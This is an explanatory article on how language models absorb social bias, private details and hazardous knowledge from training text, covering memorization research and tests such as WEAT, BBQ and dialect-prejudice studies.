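# Discrimination and information hazards from what language models have learned

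## What harms can come from what a language model has learned?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large collection of text to predict what text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People wrote most of the training text for web pages, books and forums. A model learns grammar and general knowledge from it, but also prejudices about groups of people, details about private individuals, and technical knowledge that could help someone do harm. Researchers discuss the effects of learned prejudice as discrimination, and they group private details and dangerous knowledge together as information hazards, a term borrowed from philosophy.

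### How a language model works

Strictly speaking, a language model produces probabilities, and text comes out of them in a second step. Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models*, define it as a program that represents a probability distribution p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) over sequences of tokens, which are words or smaller pieces of text. Chatbot models typically build the probability of a sequence one token at a time:

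p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of a token given everything before it. The model writes by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability should fall on "Paris". After "The nurse said that", the probability is spread over many words, and how much "she" and "he" each get depends on how people have written about nurses. The model calculates these probabilities in the same way whether they reflect a fact about France or a habit of writing about nurses.

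The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that set the strength of the connections between small processing units. These numbers store whatever the model has learned. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, training algorithms adjust these strengths when the model makes mistakes. The parameters mostly store general patterns, but they can also store details of particular documents. Researchers call storing such details memorization.

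Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns it into an instruction-tuned model, which answers questions and declines some requests. Developers do this partly by training on chosen examples and partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer. Most of the prejudice, private detail and technical knowledge enters the parameters during pretraining.

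A chatbot can also draw on text outside its parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines models with other parts, such as web access. The previous year's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that a model alone lacks facts from after its training and private facts missing from its training data. Developers therefore commonly supply relevant documents when the model is used. A model's stored knowledge is what it can produce without such help. If a website takes down a page with someone's phone number, a chatbot that searches the web will eventually stop finding the number there, but a model that memorized it during training still has it.

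### Discrimination

Much of the discussion of these harms goes back to *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a long report from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It sorts 21 risks into six areas, beginning with discrimination and information hazards. A shorter, peer-reviewed version appeared in 2022. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that combines many lists of AI risks, used the six-area scheme as a starting framework, partly because it was among the most cited.

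The group traced discrimination to the model "accurately reflecting natural speech", including its unjust and toxic tendencies. On this account, the discrimination isn't a malfunction, because training rewards a model for matching its training text. If the text treats some people unfairly, a model that matches it well will too. The text can be unfair because much of it comes from societies where inequality was normal, and because some communities appear in it far less than others.

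A model that links a religion with violence may accurately reflect what people have written and still misrepresent the people who hold that religion. It may also misrepresent the writing itself, because models can exaggerate small biases in their data, an effect that *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* calls "bias amplification".

The area contains four risks: stereotyping, toxic language such as insults and incitement, exclusionary norms, and lower performance for some languages and social groups. Exclusionary norms are definitions that leave people out, as when a model describes a family as a married man and woman with children. Lower performance fits the general explanation less well, because it often comes from missing text. It can also be hard to challenge in court, because a model may work badly for people of a particular social class or level of schooling, which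 anti-discrimination law in many countries does not typically cover.

Much stereotyping only shows up across many answers. Suppose a teacher asks a model for twenty short stories about an engineer and a cleaner who work in the same factory, and in nineteen of them the engineer is a man and the cleaner a woman. Any one story would seem unremarkable, but the set reveals an association, a learned tendency to link a group with a trait, job or status. The 2021 paper calls this "distributional" stereotyping, as opposed to "pointwise" stereotyping, which a reader can spot in a single sentence.

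The teacher's stories do representational harm, which comes from how a group is portrayed. Allocational harm comes from how jobs, care, money and other resources are distributed, and it becomes possible once an organisation uses a model to help make decisions about people. The same association between men and engineering would do allocational harm in a tool that ranked applicants for an engineering post. Either kind of harm can occur without the other, as when a tool ranks applicants unfairly but never produces offensive text.

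Allocational harm can be hard to remove, as a case from before the current chatbots suggests. Amazon built a program to rank job applicants by their CVs, and it marked down terms such as "women's chess club". Its developers corrected that, but the program still favoured men, and Amazon abandoned the project. The bias remained because the company's past hiring had favoured men and there were too few records of successful women to retrain the program on.

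### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced terms for harmful knowledge a decade before the DeepMind taxonomy. His paper *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He left out false information because many of the ways it does harm are obvious. He also did not try to assess how common or serious the hazards are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge.

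Three of the many types of information hazard that Bostrom listed bear directly on language models. A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a nuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can be dangerous even without the details because a capable person can work them out. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a harmful possibility that is already public.

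Public information can still be dangerous, even if a model trained on it reveals nothing new, as a common objection holds. Bostrom's account of attention hazards would explain this by noting that someone who wants to do harm has a huge number of options, most of them poor, so picking out the promising ones saves a great deal of searching. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* adds that a model could put information within reach of people who lack the access or the tools to find it. Neither argument shows how much difference a model makes to someone who already has a search engine and a library.

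In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues applied Bostrom's definition to models that predict private or "safety-critical" information. That information may be in the training text, or a model may be able to infer it from the text. It can come out in three ways, which need different remedies.

The most direct way a language model can cause harm is by repeating a fact stored from its training data. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with a birthday card for a retired judge, and it fills in the judge's home address, which a neighbour once posted on a forum. The judge did not post it and may not know that it is there. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* compares the model in such cases to a "storage device" for its training data. In principle, a developer could find the source of such a leak and remove it from the data before training.

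A model can also infer a fact about a person that no document states. Long before chatbots became common, researchers had used people's tweets to predict their age, political leaning and health, and what a person types into a chatbot may reveal just as much. The person need not appear in the training data, because the model infers from patterns in what other people have written. The loss of privacy looks the same to the victim, but there is no record to delete, and the 2021 paper suggested that the remedy may have to be a limit on the kinds of inference a system makes.

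The third route is combination. A staff rota, a delivery schedule and a floor plan may each be harmless but together show when a building stands empty. The 2021 paper says that future models might "triangulate" data in this way to uncover a business secret or a military strategy. It treats this as a form of inference, but combination differs from guessing about individuals. A guess about someone's religion uses a correlation to estimate a probability, whereas combination joins facts that are each stated somewhere. A developer who checked the documents one by one might therefore find nothing objectionable in any of them.

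If a user asks how to produce a weapon capable of mass casualties, a language model may return correct, usable instructions, either repeated from a single document or assembled from many ordinary ones. The DeepMind taxonomy splits this case between two areas. The model's knowledge falls under information hazards, which can arise without bad intentions. The user's purpose falls under malicious uses, which include help with code for cyber attacks and weapons.

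Even a correct answer does not necessarily lead to harm. Weidinger and others returned to the problem in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), where they proposed testing at three levels. For dangerous knowledge, a tester would first ask whether the model can output it, then how hard it is for a person to use, and finally how it could affect society at large. Testing only at the first level can give an early warning, but it cannot establish how likely the harm is.

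Bostrom's definition covers only true information, but false information can cause some of the same harms. If the chatbot had invented the judge's address, the error would fall outside that definition, and the DeepMind taxonomy would put it in a separate area, misinformation. A stranger might still turn up at somebody's door. In their 2022 version, Weidinger and colleagues noted that a false inference about a person's sexual orientation can lead to discrimination if others believe it. Truth matters more for technical instructions, because a method that does not work gives less help to someone who wants to use it, though it may still injure them.

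Hiding sensitive information is not always better. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* acknowledges that openness can also protect people, and that a simple remedy might create new forms of censorship or make useful knowledge inaccessible. Bostrom had earlier warned that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the information is worth having.

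### What had already happened by 2021

The DeepMind group finished its work in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. It marked each risk as "observed" if it had already shown up in language models, or "anticipated" if it had not but the group thought it likely enough to deserve attention.

| Risk | Area | Status in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination | Discrimination | Observed |
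| Exclusionary norms | Discrimination | Observed |
| Toxic language | Discrimination | Observed |
| Lower performance for some languages and social groups | Discrimination | Observed |
| Leaking private information | Information hazards | Observed |
| Correctly inferring private information | Information hazards | Anticipated |
| Leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information, such as security flaws or trade secrets | Information hazards | Anticipated |
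| Assisting code generation for cyber attacks, weapons or other malicious use | Malicious uses | Anticipated |

There was already plenty of evidence of discrimination. In one set of tests, OpenAI's GPT-3 completed an analogy about "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23% of the time. Private information had also leaked from a real product, the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda, which disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. The evidence for the anticipated risks was mostly plausible reasoning and results from related technologies.

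In the 2022 version, Weidinger and colleagues reclassified leaks of sensitive information as an observed risk. Their evidence included Copilot, a coding assistant that had given out working API keys, the codes that let one program use another's services. Inferring sensitive information and helping with cyber attacks remained anticipated risks. The researchers expected more of the anticipated risks to be observed over time.

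By October 2023, researchers had also put far more effort into measuring prejudice than dangerous knowledge. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* reviewed the tests its authors knew of by then and found 83 for harms of representation, though many of these covered only gender and occupation or a few other traits. Tests for leaks of private or hazardous information were scarce, but that doesn't show that the risk of such leaks is small.

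Records of real incidents also have gaps. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined 499 publicly reported incidents involving systems that generate text, images, audio or video. They linked only 25 to poor-quality training data, a category that includes data reflecting social bias, and 198 to malicious use, often to make deepfakes. The 25 incidents don't show how rare discrimination is, because the databases record single events, not patterns such as a slight preference spread over thousands of job applications. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the press favours sensational incidents. Perhaps more telling, they found that in most of the incidents the people harmed had not been using the system.

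## How does training text become stored in a model's parameters?

Before pretraining, a model's parameters are random numbers and hold no knowledge. A base model gets nearly all its abilities from repeating one exercise a huge number of times. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training program changes the parameters so that the prediction would have been slightly better. No step stores a copy of the passage.

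### Learning to predict the next word

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The nurse said that she was tired". The training program runs the first four words through the model, which calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The program then takes the negative logarithm of the probability of "she", the token that did come next. The result is the loss, a measure of how bad the prediction was. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 bits, a half gives 1 bit and a quarter gives 2 bits, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

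The program then calculates, for each parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. It does the same for "was", given everything before it, and so on through the text. The sentence leaves only tiny changes to billions of parameters, which other sentences may reinforce or undo.

Over a whole passage, the loss is

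L = −[log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

Researchers call this the cross-entropy loss. The terms in the brackets add up to the logarithm of the passage's probability, so lowering the loss makes the training text more probable.

A model cannot make every continuation highly probable, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. In an invented example, the training text has 100 sentences that begin "The nurse said that", and 90 continue with "she" and 10 with "he". If the model gives "she" a probability of q and "he" a probability of 1 − q, its average loss is −0.9 log₂ q − 0.1 log₂(1 − q).

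| Probability given to "she" | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 1 | Infinite |

The loss is lowest at q = 0.9, where the curve is flat because 0.9/q equals 0.1/(1 − q). Raising q from 0.9 to 0.99 slightly improves the prediction for 90 sentences but makes it much worse for the other 10.

The same holds for any text. As *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains, the average loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the data and is zero only when the two match. The constant is the unpredictability of the text, which in the nurse example is the remaining 0.47 bits. Neither term measures whether the text is fair or whether 90% of real nurses are women.

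Real models never reach the minimum exactly, but there is good evidence that base models come close on this point. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that if a model gave 70% to answers that were right only 60% of the time, lowering those probabilities would reduce the loss, and pretraining is unlikely to miss such an easy improvement. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that the confidence of base models reliably matched their accuracy when they answered without written reasoning. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good outputs, systematically broke this match. The tests used questions with correct answers, so they support the nurse example only indirectly.

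### From 90% to 100%

A model with well-fitted probabilities reproduces the bias in its training text. Whether it also amplifies the bias depends partly on how the software picks words. If the software draws words at random according to the probabilities, about 90 of 100 new sentences about the nurse will use "she". If it always picks the most likely word, all 100 will, even though the model's parameters are the same.

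Many systems use a setting between these extremes, called temperature. At a temperature of T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 would turn the 90% for "she" into almost 99%.

Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, measured the effect in translation programs that predate current chatbots. A German-to-English system that drew words at random produced "she" in 35% of the places where the human translation had it, compared with 4% for a system that searched for the most probable sentence. The second system had been trained far less so that the two sets of translations would be equal in quality, but fully trained systems also favoured the more common pronoun. In translations into German that pronoun was "sie", which can mean "she", "they" or "you", so the search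 favoured whichever form was frequent rather than men as such.

Amplification can also happen inside the model. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared OLMo 7B with its entire training collection, which is public. The researchers took up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the male and female words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words. On average, the split between the sexes was 25 percentage points away from even in the training text and 35 in the base model's output. Changing how words were sampled from the model made little difference, though the researchers did not test always choosing the most likely word. Some of the increase may come from the counting method, because they excluded any generated text that mentioned both sexes.

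Matching the frequencies of the training text explains a base model much better than it explains a chatbot that has been through post-training. In the same study, the fully instruction-tuned version of OLMo gave most occupations too many women. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) followed a newer model, OLMo 3, through three stages of post-training by asking it for stories about workers of unstated sex. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3 times those of the base model after the first stage and 3.1 times after the last. Secretaries and nurses were still far more likely to be women than carpenters were. The data for the first stage does not explain the rise, because it linked most of the tested occupations with men.

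The biases of finished models also vary in direction. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) pooled several models' descriptions of workers in 41 occupations and found that they underrepresented women in male-dominated jobs and overrepresented them in female-dominated ones. Favouring likely words would produce this pattern, but other causes could too.

### How much can a model memorize?

In the nurse example, the model learns a general pattern from many sentences. Memorization concerns the details of particular documents, and it is hard to define. A common test is whether a model will output a text when given its beginning. But a model can pass this test without having memorized the text. For example, a model that correctly completes "2 to the power of 100 is" may have calculated the number, even if the same calculation appeared in its training data.

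Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, deal with this by subtracting whatever general patterns can explain. They define unintended memorization as

mem(X, Θ̂, Θ) = H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂)

Here X is the training data, Θ represents the general patterns behind it, and Θ̂ is the trained model. H is entropy, the uncertainty about X, in bits, that remains once everything after the bar is known. Unintended memorization is how much knowing the trained model reduces uncertainty about its training data beyond what knowing the general patterns already does.

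Researchers can estimate how much a model has memorized of a single text by comparing the probability it gives the text with the probability from a second model, which stands in for knowledge of general patterns. Suppose a document ends with six digits of a phone number. A model that has only learned what phone numbers look like would give the right digits a probability of one in a million, or about 20 bits of uncertainty. If the trained model gives them a probability of one half, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so it has memorized about 19 bits. This estimate doesn't depend on whether anyone has made the model print the number.

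To measure how much a model can memorize, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random data. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities, so a token contained 11 bits and a sequence 704 bits. Random data has no patterns, so a model can only predict it better than chance by memorizing it. The researchers added sequences until the total amount a model memorized stopped rising. A model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits. Across models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, the limit was roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average limit only slightly, from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

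Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity would be 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Spread evenly over the training text, that capacity comes to about 0.002 bits per token, or about 2 bits for a 1,000-token document, which is enough to pick out one of four possibilities.

A model doesn't have to spread its capacity evenly across the training text. If storing a document word for word takes one bit per token on top of the general patterns, the whole capacity would hold about 29 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, or one in 500 of the 15 billion in the training text. Most documents therefore cannot be stored word for word, but millions could be, and a phone number takes up far less space than a document.

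The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from models hundreds of times smaller than this one, so applying it here is an extrapolation. The figure also depends on the task. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used a similar method but had small models memorize one random label for each short input, and found only about 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, the model with 8 billion parameters could store about 0.8 gigabytes. Nobody has settled which figure better describes a large model trained on ordinary text, but under either one, most documents cannot fit in the model.

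### Which texts does a model memorize?

Repetition matters most in determining whether a model stores a passage. Each time the passage appears in training, it shifts the parameters towards making that passage more probable, and the text in between shifts them in other directions. Wei, Godbole and colleagues tested this directly in *HUBBLE* by inserting passages into the training text of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They chose at random which passages to leave out and which to insert 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

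The researchers also tested whether a model's loss on a passage from a little-known book could show that the passage had been in the training text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the larger model, trained on 500 billion tokens, scored 0.54 for passages that appeared once in its training text, 0.73 for those that appeared 16 times and 0.996 for those that appeared 64 times. With only 100 billion tokens of training, the same number of repeats made a passage easier to detect, so detection depends on how often a text appears relative to the rest of the training text.

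Memorization also depends on when a text appears in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted the passages only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them, so a model can evidently lose a text that stops appearing in its training data. Inserting the passages only in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading them throughout.

Models are also more likely to memorize rare and distinctive text. General patterns largely predict an ordinary English sentence, so the model has little left to store. They hardly help with an unusual name, a string of digits or a sentence in a language that is almost absent from the training text, and the loss on such text stays high until the model has stored its details. Morris and colleagues trained a model with 20 million parameters on deduplicated English web text. Of the 20 texts it memorized most strongly, 17 contained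 text in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew. It could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token.

This result is compatible with the *HUBBLE* experiment, in which passages that appeared once left only a weak trace. The small model was trained on the same limited set of texts many times, whereas large models are trained on most of their text only a few times. Its result shows which texts a model memorizes first, not that a large model will memorize any rare text that appears once in its training data. A personal detail is most at risk when it is both distinctive and repeated, for instance because many websites have copied the same page. Later research has measured how often models reveal such details.

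Larger models need fewer repeats to memorize text. In the *HUBBLE* experiment, the model with 8 billion parameters memorized more than the one with 1 billion at every level of repetition. One reason may be that the same data fills a smaller share of a larger model's capacity. Song and Ye's results suggest that the smaller this share is, the less time a model takes to memorize the data. By the formula they fitted to their small models, data that fills a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes, and data that fills half takes about 3,100.

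Morris and colleagues found that when they added training text beyond a model's capacity, the model memorized less about each document and relied more on general patterns. With enough text, it could complete passages from its training data no more often than similar passages outside that data. Some text that looks leaked is therefore text the model could predict without having memorized it.

### Does each fact have a place in the network?

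For a few years, it looked plausible that a model stored each fact in one place, which might have let a developer find and delete a dangerous or private one. Each layer of a typical language model has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately and usually has more of the parameters. In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that the feed-forward parts work as a memory in which certain patterns in the input trigger certain predictions.

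A year later, Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to trace individual facts. They disrupted a model's processing of a name, then restored its internal state one place at a time to see which restorations brought back the right answer. Feed-forward layers in the middle of the network mattered a great deal. By changing the parameters of one such layer, they could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

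Later work has cast doubt on the idea that a model stores each fact in one place. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that tracing was a poor guide to which layer to edit, and that edits in other layers could work just as well. Yuheng Chen and colleagues argued in 2025 that the units that seem to hold a fact can change with the wording of the question, and that attention also plays a part. A successful edit shows that a change in one place can alter an answer, but not that the fact was stored only there.

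### Storing a fact and retrieving it

A model may answer a question wrongly because it never stored the fact or because it stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) compare the first cause to an empty shelf and the second to a lost key. They tested models' behaviour because they consider it an open question whether examining a model's internals can reliably show if it has stored a fact.

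The test used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The researchers tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original article up to just before the answer and checking whether it could complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They tested whether the model could retrieve the fact by asking four questions without the article. Two questions followed the direction of the original text, such as where Oasis first played, and two reversed it, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk.

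By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without written reasoning before the answer, they failed to retrieve roughly a quarter to a third. The test somewhat exaggerates the gap between storage and retrieval, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as retrieved only if it answered all four questions correctly. Wikipedia is also a favourable case because developers tend to prioritise it in training data, so these figures are weak evidence about facts that appear once on an obscure forum.

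Still, the failures followed a pattern that the scoring alone can't explain. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Among the facts it had stored, it could retrieve 85% of the popular ones but only 63% of the obscure ones. Most models also did worse on reverse questions, but not when they could pick the answer from a list. They had stored the link between the band and the club but couldn't retrieve it when asked an open question.

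Models can recover many of these facts if they write out their reasoning before answering. In Calderon and colleagues' test, models built for such reasoning recovered in this way 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not retrieve directly, and at most a fifth of the facts that they had not stored. This seems odd at first, because a question about where a band first played requires no reasoning.

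Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning before answering helps a model recall facts in two ways. First, it gives the model extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated many times, its accuracy on one set of factual questions rose from 21% to 26%. Second, recalling related facts helps the model reach the answer. When asked directly for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name, but it answered correctly after listing the earlier kings. Such a list helped even when the researchers supplied it and switched the reasoning off. Reasoning can also mislead the model. On the same set of questions, 41% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26% when at least one was false. Part of that difference arises because harder questions produce more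 false facts, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

Further training can also make a stored fact easier to retrieve. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning can make a model reliably give a correct answer that it used to give only rarely, without adding new knowledge. The model must already give the right answer sometimes, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. A model that answers a question about a private address or a dangerous technique wrongly may therefore still have the right answer in its parameters, and a different question, more computation or more training could retrieve it.

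## How are biased associations detected, and what do the tests show?

A model that gives a fair answer to a direct question may still have biased associations. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, report that GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed with the statement "women are bad at managing people". But when they asked it to choose whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on management and who should lead one on weddings, it tended to give management to Ben. Researchers have therefore developed indirect tests, several of which come from psychology, and have found biased associations in most of the models tested, including recent ones. They agree much less on whether such associations affect how a model treats people.

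### Distances between words

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016; published in *Science* in 2017) describes an influential early test of word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, which works like a position in space. Words that occur in similar contexts end up close together.

The researchers adapted the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words into categories. People tend to sort faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when they share one with unpleasant words. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces reaction time with similarity between embeddings. As *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) explains, each test needs two lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. The association of a single word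 w is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The size of the bias is then

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / [standard deviation of s over X and Y together]

In an invented example, X is "engineer" and "programmer", Y is "nurse" and "teacher", A is "he" and "man", and B is "she" and "woman".

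| Word | Mean similarity to A | Mean similarity to B | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| programmer | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| nurse | 0.20 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| teacher | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 |

The mean of s is 0.10 for X and −0.15 for Y, a gap of 0.25. The standard deviation of the four values is about 0.15, so d is about 1.7, which is large. To test whether the gap could be due to chance, researchers divide the target words into two equal lists in every possible way and count how often the gap is at least as big. Four words allow only six divisions, so even the largest gap would occur by chance one time in six, but real tests use longer lists.

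Caliskan and colleagues reproduced a range of known human biases in embeddings trained on web text. Some were harmless, such as a preference for flowers over insects, and some were racial. Others, such as the link between gender and certain careers, matched the actual distribution of jobs. The test, WEAT, therefore cannot distinguish a prejudice from an accurate statistic. According to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that WEAT also systematically overestimates bias. The test requires access to a model's embeddings, which the companies behind most chatbots do not provide.

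### What the benchmarks ask

Three later benchmarks test a model's output instead. Two of them, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, compare the probabilities a model assigns to different texts. StereoSet gives the model a context and compares a stereotyped continuation, an anti-stereotyped one and an unrelated one. CrowS-Pairs compares two nearly identical sentences that mention different groups. On both, a model with no overall preference would favour the stereotype half the time.

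The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) tests models with questions about short texts. Suppose a student and a pensioner both rang a help desk, and the question is who couldn't use the software. The correct answer is that there is not enough information, so naming the pensioner suggests a stereotype. Another version of the text identifies who had the problem, which shows whether the model follows the evidence even when it contradicts the stereotype. It also exposes a model that scores well on the first version by always declining to answer.

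In 2020, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues criticised research of this kind for measuring "bias" without specifying what the harm was, who would suffer it and why it was wrong. If a model assigns slightly more probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart, it is unclear who is worse off. Abdullah X adds in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) that "bias" can refer to anything from a pattern inside a model to an injury to a person. BBQ comes closer to measuring a recognisable harm, because a wrong answer is an accusation against somebody without evidence.

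Models have also become too good at BBQ. When Bai and colleagues ran their tests in 2023 and 2024, GPT-4 correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of the ambiguous questions. Later models have little room to improve, so this part of the benchmark can hardly distinguish between them. A near-perfect score also doesn't show that a model has lost its biased associations.

### Word association in chatbots

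Bai and colleagues turned the Implicit Association Test into a task for chatbots. They gave a model a shuffled list of words and asked it to write one of two labels after each. In one test, the labels were "girl" and "boy" and the words were school subjects. The score is

score = share of "girl" labels on humanities + share of "boy" labels on sciences − 1

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and even-handed labelling gives 0. In one response, GPT-4 used each label seven times and followed the stereotype five times with each, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. When the labels were "black" and "white", GPT-4 put "white" after all eight positive words and "black" after all eight negative ones.

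The researchers tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, using 33,600 prompts. On average, the models showed a bias on 19 of the 21. The exceptions were negative associations with Asian and Hispanic names. The models linked gay people with positive words, the opposite of the expected bias. Larger models tended to have stronger biases.

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the test on newer models. They kept only 15 stereotypes that had shown a consistent bias before, so their averages do not describe stereotypes in general. They ran each test 50 times with written reasoning and 50 times without it.

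| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without reasoning, all the models still had substantial biases. Reasoning cut the score by more than two thirds in the OpenAI and Anthropic models but made almost no difference in the other two. The Claude result isolates the effect of reasoning better, because the OpenAI comparison involves two different models.

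To test whether reasoning weakens associations in general, Apsel and Jones used words with no social meaning. "Restore" usually appears near pleasant words and "cause" near unpleasant ones, although people rate both as neutral. Reasoning did not reduce these associations in any model. A plausible explanation is that reasoning lets a model apply what it learned about stereotypes in post-training, while the association itself remains in the parameters. Apsel and Jones also say that reasoning may only improve scores on this test.

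Similar biases also appear in Spanish and toward a group the original study did not cover. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) applied the same method to seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most categories they paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender".

How much these scores mean is debatable. A model is told to choose a label for every word, even when neither fits, so a weak preference can produce an extreme score. Some labels are also ambiguous. "Dark" and "light" describe skin but also moods and weather, which Apsel and Jones suggest may be why reasoning had so little effect on the skin-tone test. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing the scores with human ones, because the human test measures reaction times. They also don't necessarily want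 a model to score zero, since such a model might be unable to recognise a stereotype.

### Judging people by their dialect

Word-association tests name the groups they compare, but people often show prejudice without any group being named. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether models judge people by how they write. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in standard American English, so that "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" became "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They inserted each text into a prompt that did not mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and measured the probability of adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy".

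For each adjective, the researchers compared its probability after the two versions. If a model gave "lazy" a probability of 2% after the African American version and 1% after the standard one, it would be associating the dialect with laziness. They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Tweets that did not match in meaning gave similar results.

The adjectives came from a series of studies of Americans' ethnic stereotypes that began in 1933. The models' associations with the dialect most closely matched the 1933 answers and were even more negative. But when the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives. A general bias against dialects or non-standard spelling did not adequately explain the results, since Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text had different effects.

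African American English also affected the models' hypothetical decisions. The models matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English. Real courts consider more than one tweet, so these figures show that dialect can affect a decision when the models have no other basis for it.

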